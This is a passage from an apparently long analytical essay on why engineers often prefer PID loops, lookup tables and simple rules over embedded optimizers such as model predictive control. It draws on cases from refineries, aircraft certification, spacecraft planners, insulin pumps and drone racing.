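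Inability could still explain some of this, since nonlinear problems are usually nonconvex. Pluymers, Ludlage and colleagues, who built a nonlinear controller for industrial use and demonstrated it on a chemical batch reactor, listed stability and computational complexity among the unsolved research problems. But PID loops did better in the Tennessee Eastman simulation for a reason that a faster solver would not have changed. The engineer who ran the comparison concluded that the plant had too many competing goals and special cases to fit into a conventional MPC problem.

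There are exceptions. The 2011 review, which Skogestad co-wrote, mentions numerous installations of nonlinear MPC for starting up boilers, with reported energy savings of about 15% per start. Skogestad also thinks academic work on MPC, especially nonlinear MPC, has probably done more for mechanical systems, partly because their physics is easier to model and partly because one design can be used in many identical machines.

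Engineers still develop nonlinear MPC for individual processes. *Nonlinear model predictive temperature control of a cooling process for steel strips* (Niederer, Zeman and colleagues, 2025), for example, applies it to steel whose internal structure changes as it cools. A single project can't show that such controllers have become common, and Skogestad's report gives an expert's judgement rather than a count. A new survey of vendors would show whether nonlinear MPC's share has moved from 2%. If it hasn't, the computing load that Qin and Badgwell blamed in 2003 was probably not what held adoption back.

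## Whether adoption followed better verification

Refineries and rocket companies could use optimizers once computers were fast enough, because a failure would do little damage or a backup would contain it. Airlines can't accept failures so easily. If engineers have kept optimizers out of aircraft because they couldn't verify them, better proofs should lead to their adoption after a lag. Methods of proof have improved a lot since about 2015, but engineers have mostly dealt with the problem by changing the design so that they have less to prove.

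### Flight control

The PID loops that fly an airliner use gain scheduling, meaning their constants change with flight conditions. Doubling the airspeed roughly quadruples the force a control surface such as an elevator produces, so constants that suit low speeds would make the aircraft overreact at high speeds. Engineers work out good constants for many combinations of speed and altitude and store them in a table, and the flight computer blends the nearest entries. If the right constant is 2 at 100 metres per second, it is about 0.5 at 200. At 150 the right value is about 0.9, but a straight-line blend gives 1.25, so the table needs more entries in between.

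Samad and colleagues attribute the survival of these control loops at least partly to certification. They add that manufacturers use advanced control methods extensively to design and verify the loops. These companies therefore know how to optimize, but they still equip the aircraft with a lookup table instead of an optimizer that runs in flight.

The certification rules suit a gain schedule, which is a table, well. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* reports that current standards assume engineers specify a system's behaviour explicitly, trace each requirement to the code, and verify the result with repeatable tests. An engineer can test a gain schedule at each entry and between entries. MPC has no such list of entries, because the aircraft's response depends on the model, the penalties and the limits all at once.

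Regulators and space agencies do accept sophisticated methods that produce fixed rules. The European Space Agency's Rosetta probe, launched in 2004 to visit a comet, was the first spacecraft to use a type of robust control, in which engineers search at design time for one rule that tolerates a range of model errors. Samad and colleagues say the agency chose it only because traditional designs could not point the probe accurately enough with its large, flexible solar panels. Engineers in a conservative industry adopted an unfamiliar method when the familiar one failed. If gain-scheduled PID had failed on airliners in the same way, manufacturers would have had a stronger reason to pay for certifying something else. Its success there is some evidence for the inferiority hypothesis, even if engineers give certification as their reason for avoiding embedded optimizers.

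### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967 an X-15 rocket plane broke up over California, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. The accident often comes up in arguments about advanced flight control because this X-15 had an adaptive controller, which adjusted its own constants in flight.

The controller raised its gain, the strength of its response to an error, until it detected a slight oscillation in the control surfaces, then backed off. This kept the response about as strong as it could safely be, from thick air to the edge of space, without a table of constants for different speeds or a measurement of air density. The same aircraft had made 64 earlier flights.

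On the last flight, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls during the climb. The plane's nose drifted away from its direction of travel, and Adams apparently misread an instrument and made the error worse. The plane went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It recovered into a steep dive, but then the controller began a large pitching oscillation. The control surfaces were already moving as fast as they could, and the system failed to reduce its gain as the air thickened. The forces tore the plane apart. NASA's investigators attributed the loss of control to distraction, the misread instrument and possibly vertigo, with the electrical fault adding to the pilot's workload.

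The adaptive controller probably didn't start the accident, though it may have prevented a recovery. It followed a fixed procedure for changing its gain and never compared possible manoeuvres, so it wasn't an embedded optimizer, and the accident isn't evidence that search is dangerous in flight. The accident does show why a certifier needs more than a good flight record. The procedure relied on the control surfaces keeping up with the commands, and 64 flights had not shown what would happen in a dive where they couldn't.

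The accident also did not lead to a lasting ban on adaptation. The Airbus A350, for example, has a certified adaptive fault detector, though the detector does not steer the aircraft.

### Proving when a solver will finish

An engineer can work out the longest time a solver will take by tracing its steps on every problem it could be given. Suppose a heater can run at any power from 0 to 4 kilowatts, and a controller plans one quarter-hour ahead with the penalties used earlier. Without those power limits, the best setting in kilowatts would be 20.75 minus the room's temperature in °C. An active-set solver calculates this first. Between 16.75 °C and 20.75 °C the answer is within the limits, so the solver stops. In a colder room the answer is above 4, and in a warmer one it is below 0, so the solver fixes the power at the limit and does a second calculation. The solver therefore needs at most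 two calculations at any temperature.

*A Unifying Complexity Certification Framework for Active-Set Methods for Convex Quadratic Programming* (Arnström and Axehill, 2020) does this for problems with many variables. Its method starts with the whole range of conditions the controller might face and divides it wherever the solver would take a different step. This produces groups of conditions like those in the pendulum example, and the group that requires the most solver steps gives the exact worst case. Engineers can also use the list of steps to tailor the solver to the problem.

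This method is difficult to apply to aircraft because the numbers in an aircraft's model change as it speeds up. Wu and colleagues point out that bounds calculated from one set of numbers don't carry over to problems whose data vary with time. Their own solver uses a fixed number of iterations that doesn't depend on those numbers, so an engineer can calculate it before knowing how fast the aircraft will be flying. The solver first rescales the problem so that its measure of error starts at no more than the number of constraints plus one. Each iteration then reduces this measure by a fixed percentage, about 4% with 99 constraints.

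Wu and colleagues tried the solver on a model of the AFTI-16, an experimental version of the F-16 fighter, where the controller has 50 milliseconds to respond.

| Steps in the plan | Solving time | Average tracking cost | Average violation of limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 ms | 42.62 | 0 |
| 10 | 8.7 ms | 42.56 | 0 |
| 15 | 22.8 ms | 42.53 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 47.6 ms | 42.45 | 0.0009 |
| 25 | 86.3 ms | 41.48 | 0.0103 |

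At 15 steps, the controller began to break its limits slightly because the longer problems were numerically harder. A stricter tolerance would have fixed this but taken more time, so Wu and colleagues chose 10 steps. These times come from a 2024 desktop computer. On a processor ten times slower, the 10-step plan would take 87 milliseconds and miss the deadline. The 5-step plan would take 16 milliseconds, and its tracking cost is less than 0.2% higher. A slow flight computer would therefore hardly be an obstacle in this example.

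Wu, Che and colleagues (2025), in *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP*, say that most MPC solvers have to trade off a certified worst-case solve time against a good average one. Their newer solver, for problems where each variable has only an upper and a lower limit, offers the same kind of guarantee as their earlier one and is five times faster.

Even when the number of iterations is known exactly, the running time can vary, because the same arithmetic can take longer if the processor has to fetch data from slower memory or handle an interrupt. *Microsecond-Class Powered-Descent Optimization via Exact Condensation and Strong Convex Regularization* (2026) presents a rocket-landing solver that runs in microseconds on a desktop computer, and cautions that this does not certify a worst-case time. Even with a proof about the algorithm, engineers preparing it for flight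 would need measurements on the real processor, fixed clock and cache settings, control of interrupts and a qualified compiler. They would also have to test the solver with the flight hardware and simulate many combinations of navigation error, changed targets and uncertain thrust.

### Proving that the code is correct

A programmer can also make a mistake when turning a correct algorithm into code. *Experiments in Verification of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2018) notes that an earlier proof that a solver always finishes did not cover the solver's code.

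Cohen, Feron and Garoche (2020), in *Verification and Validation of Convex Optimization Algorithms for Model Predictive Control*, closed much of this gap for one solver. They chose the ellipsoid method, which is slow but easy to reason about. It starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, large enough to contain every allowed plan. The solver examines the plan at the centre. If that plan breaks a limit, the limit shows which half of the ellipsoid can't contain the best plan. If it breaks none, the slope of the penalty shows this instead. The solver discards that half, draws the smallest ellipsoid around the other half, and repeats. With n unknowns, each round multiplies the volume by at most

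e^(−1 / (2(n + 1)))

With 16 unknowns, each round shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by at least 2.9%, so an engineer can calculate how many rounds will make it small enough that the best plan found is within the permitted error.

To check the code, the programmer attaches a contract to each piece of it. For example, a contract might be that if the ellipsoid contains the best plan before a piece runs, the new ellipsoid still contains it afterwards. One program turns the contracts into mathematical statements and another tries to prove them. If it proves them all, the code meets its contracts for every possible input, which testing could not establish. Cohen and colleagues built a tool that takes a description of an MPC problem and writes both the code and the contracts.

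Rounding errors complicate this because they slightly misplace the computed ellipsoid, which could then cut off the best plan. Cohen and colleagues make each ellipsoid 0.07% wider to compensate. In their example, a laboratory helicopter attached to a stand has to land without hitting the ground. Widening the ellipsoids raised the number of rounds from 5,528 to 6,817. One solution took about 0.2 seconds on a desktop processor, and the controller needed a new one every half-second. A real aircraft usually needs new solutions much more often.

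The proof also has gaps. Cohen and colleagues analyzed rounding by hand, so no program checked that part. The contracts cover only the solver, not whether the helicopter flies well. The faster solvers that engineers prefer would be harder to verify this way, because guaranteeing their numerical accuracy is very difficult.

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that onboard solvers still lacked the qualification that civil aircraft and crewed rockets require. Neither kind of proof seems to have led to certified use on an aircraft by 2026, though companies don't always publicize their control methods. *Real-Time Model Predictive Control Algorithms for Autonomous Spacecraft Guidance* (2026) still describes flight-ready code as a goal. It explains that someone must review and certify every line that runs on board, which rules out large general-purpose mathematical libraries. Engineers have to rewrite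 the routines they need with basic arithmetic and simple loops.

This absence is so far only weak evidence about either hypothesis. The A350 took about eight years from launch to its first commercial flight, so an airliner designed around a solver that was proved correct in 2020 would probably not be carrying passengers yet. If the absence lasted until 2040, it would be much stronger evidence.

### What aviation regulators accept

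Regulators have recently focused mostly on machine learning. A hand-written solver has no training data, so it would presumably go through the ordinary software standards. Still, the new machine-learning rules show how much evidence regulators want before they accept an unfamiliar kind of program.

Aviation software has five assurance levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European regulator, EASA, will at first accept machine learning only if no learned part is at level A or B and the training uses labelled examples and happens before deployment. The American regulator, the FAA, decides case by case and wants to begin with less critical uses. Like EASA, it will at first approve only systems that do not learn in service.

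The FAA and Collins Aerospace have agreed on how to show that one such system complies with the rules. The system suggests a cruising altitude, which the pilot can ignore, so it is at level D. Collins replaced a conventional algorithm that needed a lot of computing with a small neural network, which is a case of amortized optimization. Collins is one of the few companies to take machine learning through this process (one of the three people who described it works for Collins). Regulators considered the unfamiliar network because it would reduce the computing needed on the aircraft.

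Detailed rules are arriving slowly. EASA (2026) lists a first proposal of November 2025 on trustworthy AI and new draft guidance of June 2026. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. Industry and regulators are also writing a joint standard for machine learning, through a committee that began work in 2019. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as its publication target, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft due at the end of December 2026. In the meantime, a company that wanted to certify a new kind of flight software would have had to negotiate the requirements itself, which adds to the cost of verification even if the software is perfectly reliable.

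### Collision avoidance with a table

Large passenger aircraft carry a system that tells the pilot to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote the rules of the older version, TCAS, by hand and revised them over many years. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table that a computer works out before deployment.

The designers begin with a model of how two aircraft might move and a list of penalties. A collision has an extremely large penalty, and an unnecessary alert has a small one because pilots stop trusting a system that gives too many. The computer then works backwards from the moment the aircraft pass each other, a method called dynamic programming.

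In a toy version, the penalty is 100 points for a collision and 5 for each order to climb. If the pilot gets no order, the vertical gap has a 50% chance of staying the same, a 25% chance of growing by one unit, and a 25% chance of shrinking by one unit. A gap of zero can't shrink, so it has a 50% chance of staying the same and a 50% chance of growing by one unit. An order makes the gap grow by one unit. The aircraft collide if the gap is zero when they pass.

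| Steps before passing | Gap | Cost of waiting | Cost of climbing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 5 | Climb |
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 5 | Climb |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | Wait |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 | Wait |
| 2 | 1 | 3.75 | 5 | Wait |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 5 | Wait |

The computer fills in the first three rows, then uses the lower value in each to fill in the other three. With two steps left, waiting is better even when the gap is zero, because the pilot can still climb at the next step and the gap may grow by itself. The real table also covers vertical speeds and the last advice given, and its model allows for pilots who respond late or not at all.

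In flight, ACAS X estimates where the other aircraft might be, averages the stored costs over those possibilities, and gives the advice with the lowest average. This last step compares a few actions against an objective, so ACAS X is a borderline case of an embedded optimizer. But all of the planning happens on the ground, where the computer can take as long as it needs.

Computing the table before flight makes verification much easier. The designers simulated millions of encounters based on recorded radar data and adjusted the costs where the advice was poor. Researchers could also examine the finished table directly, which an optimizer that planned in flight would not have had. One group worked out mathematically which advice would keep two aircraft apart under stated assumptions about how pilots fly, and found situations in which the table's advice was not safe by that standard.

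The standards for ACAS X came out in 2018. By then engineers had a method for certifying its answers without certifying a planner in the aircraft, which supports the idea that they redesign to avoid the need for proof. It is less clear that they would have preferred a run-time planner if they could have certified one. An encounter between two aircraft involves few enough quantities to fit in a table, and looking up an answer is fast. A table is a much worse option for a problem with dozens of quantities. The table for the version intended for drones took up about 2 gigabytes, and researchers trained a set of small neural networks to replace it.

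### Planners on spacecraft

Since 1999, when hardly any of these proofs existed, spacecraft have carried planners that search while operating. Planning on board is unusually useful for a distant spacecraft, which often can't wait for instructions because a radio signal can take many minutes to reach Earth.

Remote Agent controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe for parts of several days in May 1999. Controllers gave it goals instead of a list of commands, and its planner searched for a schedule of engine firings, camera pointings and other activities that would achieve them. A separate program, the executive, carried out the schedule. On the second day the executive failed to turn off the engine because two of its processes were each waiting for the other. Months of ground testing had never produced the unlucky timing that caused this. Engineers stopped the experiment, found the fault, and completed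 the remaining goals on 21 May.

The most serious failure of this early embedded search came from ordinary software, not from the planner. Before the flight, researchers had applied an automated proof tool to one part of the executive and found five errors. The error that occurred in space was the same type as one of those five, but in a part they had not analysed. Better verification would have helped even if a fixed list of commands had replaced the planner.

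NASA next used an onboard planner for routine work on Earth Observing-1, a satellite launched in 2000. Its software examined images on board for signs of events such as volcanic eruptions and floods. When the software found one, the planner changed the schedule to take more pictures. It repaired the existing schedule by finding conflicts, such as two observations at once, and moving or deleting activities until no conflicts were left. The planner went into use in 2003 and 2004 and ran until the mission ended in 2017. The project's engineers estimated that automation saved more than $1 million a year in operating costs.

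Engineers took this risk without a proof that the planner was correct. Other software checked the planner's commands and could reject unsafe ones, and the satellite kept its original protection against faults. The satellite had also completed its main mission in 2001, so losing it would have mattered much less than losing a new one. They reduced the loss L in the rule for when an optimizer is worthwhile, instead of waiting for a lower probability of failure.

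The Perseverance rover is far more valuable. Activities on Mars often take less time than planners on Earth allow for, so a fixed timetable wastes time and energy. The rover's onboard planner, which came into use in 2023, can start later activities early. But it does very little search. It takes the activities in order of priority and schedules each one if it fits, without going back to change earlier choices.

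Scheduling activities in order of priority can give a poor schedule. Suppose the rover has a free hour and could do one activity that takes 40 minutes and is worth 10 points, or two that take 30 minutes each and are worth 8 and 7. The planner schedules the first because it has the highest priority, which leaves too little time for either of the others. Doing the other two would have scored 15. Engineers developed ground software that simulates how a day might go and adjusts the priorities, which moves much of the search for a good schedule back to Earth.

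Between 1999 and 2023, NASA went from a planner that searched through whole schedules to one that barely searches, even though its verification methods had improved. NASA may have cared more about predictable behaviour as the stakes rose. But the rover's processor is slow and has many other jobs, so a shortage of computing power could equally explain the change.

The rover's driving software makes the first explanation less convincing. It ranks many possible paths, then separately tests whether the wheels and body would stay clear of rocks on the best ones. The rover takes the first path that passes. Its builders used this software for most of the distance the rover drove in its first Martian year. They trusted an optimizer with a very expensive vehicle because the vehicle's safety didn't depend on the ranking. If the ranking is bad, the rover takes a slow route, and only an error in the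 safety test can drive it into a rock.

### Answers that are cheap to check

For some problems, checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. For example, a pump runs most cheaply at 10 litres a second, but its pipe can take only 8. A solver reports a flow of 8 and a multiplier of 4 for the pipe's limit. A short program can confirm with four checks that this flow is the best one.

- The flow is within the limit.
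- The price is not negative.
- The slope of the cost, 2 × (8 − 10) = −4, and the price add up to zero.
- The price is above zero only because the flow is at the limit.

A faulty solver that reported a flow of 7 and a price of 6 would pass the first three checks and fail the last. Similar conditions work for any convex problem of the kind Wu and colleagues solve. Engineers could then verify only the checker, which is a few lines of arithmetic, and not the solver. In nonconvex problems, a checker generally can't show that a plan is the best, but it can show that a path misses every tree, which is usually what safety requires.

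*Experiments in Verification of Linear Model Predictive Control* argues that checking answers after the fact is incompatible with optimization during operation. If a plan fails the check at the deadline, the controller has no time to find another. This objection is decisive if there is no backup. If a simple backup controller is ready to take over, a failed check only reduces performance somewhat, but the backup must then be good enough to certify by itself.

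EASA applies a similar principle to AI tools that aviation companies use in their work, though not to solvers that fly aircraft. It says a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but does need it if a safety-related activity relies on the output without that check. A design office can therefore use an optimizer nobody has proved correct, provided someone checks the designs.

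Amazon's cloud service uses a solver on this principle to check access policies, the rules customers set for who can read their files. Suppose a policy allows any request that comes from the customer's network or has a field indicating that the reader followed a link from the customer's website. Amazon's software translates the policy into logic and uses a solver to look for a request from an outsider that the policy would allow. It would find one here, because anyone can fill in that field. The customer can confirm the problem by applying the policy to that one request.

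When the solver finds no such request, the customer has nothing to try out and must either trust the solver or have it produce a proof that a small program can check line by line. The answer is easy to check without this extra work only when the solver does find a request. The solver is also a borderline optimizer, because a request either gets through or doesn't, and no request is better than another.

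Amazon was using this system by 2018 and reported about a billion solver queries a day by 2022. It did not wait for anyone to prove the solvers correct. A slow solver does no immediate harm, because the service can treat a policy as unsafe until it has an answer. A solver that wrongly approves a policy leaves the customer's files exposed, but they would have been exposed without the check too. A simpler program could search for known bad patterns, but it would miss combinations nobody had thought of, because policies can combine rules in too many ways to list.

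## Whether simpler designs persist and win once optimizers are reliable

The inferiority hypothesis also predicts that simpler designs will persist in new products and do well in fair comparisons with reliable optimizers. Persistence is easy to observe but has several possible causes, so direct comparisons are better evidence, though they are scarcer.

### What control engineers expected

The March 2018 survey in which respondents rated PID control and MPC so highly also included questions about the future. It went to the 77 members of the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), and 66 replied. It also covered 14 other kinds of method, including adaptive control, which the X-15 controller used.

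| Method | High impact now | High impact expected | Low or no impact expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 78% | 6% |
| MPC | 62% | 85% | 2% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 44% | 17% |

Members expected MPC to overtake PID, which fits the inability hypothesis, though more than three-quarters also expected PID to remain important. But they were optimistic about nearly every method, with only PID and the estimation of unmeasured quantities as exceptions (Samad, 2018, *IFAC Industry Committee*). Four methods, including adaptive control, gained more than MPC's 23 points. Some of MPC's expected gain may therefore reflect the general confidence of people who work on advanced control. PID was listed only as a familiar method for comparison, according to IFAC's newsletter article on the survey.

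It isn't clear how far ahead the members were looking. Samad and colleagues give ten years in their text but five in their table, and the newsletter also gives five.

The larger problem is still that the survey measured the opinions of a committee, about half of whose members worked in universities. Of the 14 respondents with a background in aerospace, 64% said MPC had a high impact, compared with 59% of the 34 from the process industries, even though refineries run MPC and airliners don't. The question covered all industries, so the aerospace engineers may have had refineries in mind, in which case their answers are weak evidence about aircraft. One member commented that older techniques such as ratio and cascade control were important and underused, which is also Skogestad's complaint.

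### Optimizers on top of simple loops

PID and MPC can both have a high impact because they often do different jobs in the same plant. For example, a PID loop might measure a room's temperature every few seconds and adjust the heater to hold a setpoint. Every quarter-hour, an MPC layer uses the evening's electricity prices to choose that setpoint, perhaps 22 °C before the price rises and 19 °C afterwards. The PID loop corrects for draughts and for a heater slightly weaker than rated, so the MPC layer can use a much simpler model, in which the room reaches any setpoint within about ten minutes.

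This is cascade control with an optimizer as the outer controller. *Industrial Experience with State-Space Model Predictive Control*, by Vogel and Downs, describes combining MPC with conventional control at Eastman Chemical. A Siemens application note shows the same arrangement on a simulated chemical plant, with an MPC block as the master controller. The block adjusts six quantities to control five others, and accounts for three measured disturbances.

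A plant that adds an MPC layer keeps its PID loops whichever hypothesis is right, so their survival barely favors either one (the Bayes factor is close to 1). The competition is over how to coordinate those loops, which an engineer can do with MPC or with a hand-built arrangement of ratios, cascades and selectors. Myke King, the control engineer whom Skogestad quotes, thinks it was right for MPC to replace many of the more complicated hand-built arrangements. He adds that such arrangements still outperform MPC in many other applications.

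Engineers can also divide the optimizer itself into modules. *Distributed Model Predictive Control of a Benchmark Chemical Plant* compares one MPC controller for a whole plant with separate controllers for its parts, working either alone or in coordination. The coordinated controllers did better than the isolated ones and avoided the risks and burdens of one very large calculation. So engineers can have separate, manageable parts without giving up search.

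Even where a hand-built arrangement still does the coordinating, the reason may be habit. In 1942 John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols published rules for choosing the three constants of a PID controller. Skogestad describes the rules as rather aggressive, with no way to adjust them. They remained the most common choice for at least 50 years, although better rules were just as simple to use. Academics had long considered PID obsolete and did not work seriously on improving it until after about 1980. Half a century of use showed that the old rules were acceptable, but few people had looked for anything better. Finding out whether a simple design is better requires testing it against an optimizer on the same task.

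### A simulated chemical plant

In 1990 two Eastman engineers, Downs and Vogel, gave academics a simulated chemical plant with many of the difficulties people in industry face. This is the Tennessee Eastman challenge, which Skogestad cites against MPC. The plant makes two products from four reactants, with unwanted side reactions and a recycle stream that returns unused material to the reactor. A controller has to keep the plant within its limits while feeds vary and equipment malfunctions. The plant's units affect one another strongly, which should favour MPC.

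In *Decentralized control of the Tennessee Eastman Challenge Process* (1996), Ricker controlled the plant with separate loops. He first decided how to set the production rate, then designed the other loops, including those for tank levels, around that choice. The system met all the specifications despite large disturbances, and it could maximize production for each of the three standard product mixes even after the plant lost its supply of one reactant. Production rate and product quality varied less than in previous studies. Ricker had earlier helped to build a nonlinear MPC controller for the same plant, and he concluded that it offered little if any advantage. The separate loops even handled constraints better, which is supposed to be MPC's strength.

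Skogestad's account of fixed loops suggests how a simpler design could win even against a reliable optimizer. A loop ties one measurement to one valve, so an engineer can specify directly what should happen in a given situation. For example, if a tank gets too full, its loop cuts the feed. In model predictive control (MPC), the engineer has to express the same requirement as a penalty and weigh it against every other penalty. Five competing aims give ten pairs to balance, and 20 give 190. The drawback of fixed loops is that someone has to decide which measurement goes with which valve, and the right choice may be far from obvious in a strongly interacting plant.

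Ricker's result is good evidence that a hand-made design can beat an optimizer on a difficult task. Because the plant was a computer program, models were unusually easy to get, so the result doesn't depend on the cost of modelling that deters real plants from using MPC. The evidence is limited, though, because the optimizer dates from the mid-1990s, when solvers for nonlinear problems were much slower and less dependable. Ricker also designed the loops after working on the optimizer had taught him how the plant behaved. The result covers only one plant, a simulation that nobody has to operate as a job.

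Eastman supplied the best-known case of simple loops winning, but its experience with real plants was different, and it uses optimizers itself. In *Linking Control Strategy Design and Model Predictive Control*, Downs calls MPC an effective tool because it can handle limits, interactions and processes that unfold at different speeds. He reports problems as well as successes and stresses that the result depends on the control strategy around the MPC.

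### Insulin pumps in a clinical trial

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and an algorithm adjusts the pump. This is a useful test because the products are recent enough that old equipment matters little, and computing is easy when the algorithm has minutes to decide, but reliability is essential because an overdose can kill.

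Delay is the main difficulty in controlling glucose, because insulin injected under the skin takes time to act and sensor readings lag behind blood glucose. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* gives this as one reason researchers came to favour MPC, which can act on a predicted rise in glucose, while PID responds only after the rise appears. The other reason is that engineers can adapt MPC to each patient by changing its model's parameters.

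Pinsker, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Crossover Comparison of Personalized MPC and PID Control Algorithms*, tested this directly. After a pilot with 10 people, another 20 adults used both controllers, in random order, in supervised 27.5-hour sessions. They announced dinner and breakfast to the system, but not the lunch that followed, which contained 65 grams of carbohydrate. The target range was 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood.

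| Measure | MPC | PID |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the target range | 74.4% | 63.7% |
| Average glucose over the session | 138 mg/dL | 160 mg/dL |
| Average glucose for five hours after the unannounced lunch | 181 mg/dL | 220 mg/dL |

MPC kept people in range for almost three hours longer per session, with no significant difference in the time they spent dangerously low. The trial was small, though. The difference in time in range had a p-value of 0.020, the probability of a gap at least this large if the controllers were equally good. A common rule of thumb limits the Bayes factor that such a result can provide to

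−1 / (e × p × ln p)

which here is about 4.7 in favour of a real difference. That is useful evidence but far from conclusive.

Harvard SEAS (2016), the engineering school where two of the researchers worked, called the study the first real head-to-head clinical comparison of the two methods. One of those researchers, Francis Doyle (not the Doyle who studied LQG), found it remarkable that a very basic version of MPC had won. The PID controller was basic too, but both controllers kept track of insulin already injected, because a pump can give too much if earlier doses aren't counted. For example, if the PID rule by itself calls for 2 units an hour and the insulin still in the body justifies subtracting 1.5, the pump delivers 0.5. The PID controller therefore contained a small model, although it did no search.

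Garry Steil, who had led early work on PID for insulin, criticized the comparison. In their reply, *Response to Comment on Pinsker et al*, the researchers agreed that both methods come in many variants and that many trials of PID had succeeded. They defended the trial as a fair comparison of generic versions, which they had designed from the same model and tuned on the same simulator. They also disclosed that Doyle and a colleague received royalties on patents for the MPC algorithms.

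The reply also reports that PID did slightly better than MPC in simulation, though not significantly, but MPC did better in patients. Ricker compared his controllers for the chemical plant only in simulation, so one should be careful about assuming that they would have ranked the same way in a real plant.

### Insulin pumps on sale

In 2014, Johansen listed medical devices among the products that made little use of MPC. That is no longer true of insulin pumps. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) reports that CamAPS FX, Omnipod 5, DBLG1 and Control-IQ all use MPC, while Medtronic's MiniMed 780G uses PID. Some systems labelled "MPC" combine a predictive model with fixed safety rules, and the label doesn't guarantee that a pump compares many dosing plans. Still, most manufacturers in this new, safety-critical market chose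 predictive control. They had little trouble with hardware. In the study *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, CamAPS FX ran on an ordinary Samsung phone and adjusted the insulin every 8 to 12 minutes.

Medtronic is the exception, and it matters because the company launched the 780G in 2020, when MPC was plainly available. Medtronic may have kept PID partly out of inertia, since its earlier pump also used it. But the 780G also adds features to PID. Bombaci, Passanisi and colleagues (2025), in *Long‐term use of Minimed™ 780G in children and adolescents*, describe a PID algorithm with fuzzy logic (rules that work with degrees of "high" or "rising"), automatic correction doses and meal detection. *Closed-loop therapy* adds that it learns from the user. These additions address some of the weaknesses MPC's supporters point out. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop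 Insulin Delivery*, a recent review, credits PID with transparency and robustness but notes that it responds only after glucose has left its target, which makes it slow after meals. A pump that detects a meal can give extra insulin sooner.

The enhanced PID controller does well in ordinary use. *Closed-loop therapy* reports that more than 100,000 users of the 780G spent an average of 72% of their time in range and only 2% below it. In *Real‐world glycaemic outcomes observed with the use of Medtronic 780G, Tandem Control‐IQ*, Khan, Sivanantham and colleagues (2026) compared 213 adults at a London hospital trust before and after they switched to one of three systems. The gains in the table are adjusted for differences such as patients' starting glucose control and previous treatment.

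| System | Type of algorithm | Patients | Gain in time in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | PID with additions | 38 | 21.1 points |
| Omnipod 5 | MPC | 94 | 15.2 points |
| Control-IQ | MPC | 81 | 10.1 points |

These results don't show that PID beats MPC, because the patients were not assigned at random and the three systems used different sensors. If one sensor reads 5% low, a true glucose of 185 shows as 176 and counts as in range. For this reason, Khan and colleagues say their results can't establish that any system is superior. The systems also have different glucose targets, and patients on a system with a lower target will tend to spend less time above the range, whatever its algorithm. Other studies comparing the 780G with Control-IQ have had conflicting results on whether there is any difference.

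Pooling trials doesn't settle the matter either. *Effectiveness and safety of a model predictive control (MPC) algorithm*, a meta-analysis, found that MPC systems raised time in range by 12.6 points over conventional treatment and PID systems by 9.6. But the plausible range for PID ran from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 22.9, so PID could be no better than conventional treatment or much better than MPC. Galeano and colleagues mention another analysis that ranks the 780G highest, but warn that it relies on indirect comparisons between quite different trials. No randomized trial has compared the commercial systems directly.

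The 2016 trial measured G, the gain in the decision rule, only against a generic PID controller, and found a substantial gain of nearly 11 points. Against a PID controller with several years of additions, the gain looks smaller and may have vanished. This roughly fits the weak form of the inferiority hypothesis, but the additions also made the PID controller less simple. Most manufacturers who were free to choose still preferred MPC, so the market as a whole fits the inability hypothesis better.

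### Racing drones

Engineers built the simpler controllers in the plant and the insulin pumps largely by hand. A win for a rule that came from design-time optimization instead of hand design shows that a finished artifact can do well without searching, but it gives little support to the idea that engineers do best with separate parts they understand.

Drone racing, in which a drone must fly through a series of gates as fast as possible, is a clear example. The drone's controller must act many times a second. In 2023 Yunlong Song and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel compared controllers that optimize in flight with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to a reward. The network outperformed the optimizers. After only minutes of training on a standard workstation, it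 also beat human pilots, reaching 108 kilometres an hour and accelerating at more than 12 times the force of gravity.

Song and colleagues concluded that the network's advantage came from having a better objective, not from optimizing its objective better than its rivals optimized theirs. In the usual method, a planner works out a path or trajectory through the gates, and a controller makes the drone follow it. If a gust pushes the drone a metre wide of that path, a controller that scores plans by their distance from the path will steer back to it, even if the fastest way to the next gate is now a new curve. The network was rewarded for progress through the gates, so it could take the new curve.

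The training also covered many simulated drones with different physical properties, so a policy that succeeded only if the model was exactly right would have scored badly. This reduces optimizers' tendency to choose plans that look good because the model is wrong.

Critics of optimizers can claim this result as a win only with caution, because the losing design was the more modular one. Its separate planner and controller were easier to understand, but the boundary between them limited it. The winning network is a single block whose internal reasoning is hard to read, which makes the result uncomfortable for anyone who prefers designs that engineers can check part by part.

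Defenders of inability can reply that engineers split the task partly because a solver couldn't optimize the whole race within a few milliseconds. With a faster solver and a better model, engineers could give MPC the same objective as the network. In 2024 Angel Romero, Song and Davide Scaramuzza, from the same group, moved in that direction. They described a controller whose last stage is a small MPC solver, with reinforcement learning setting the objective it optimizes. They reported that keeping the solver helped the drone cope with conditions outside its training. If that advantage holds up, the best racing controller may contain an embedded optimizer, though one that depends on a great deal of training.

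### Legged robots

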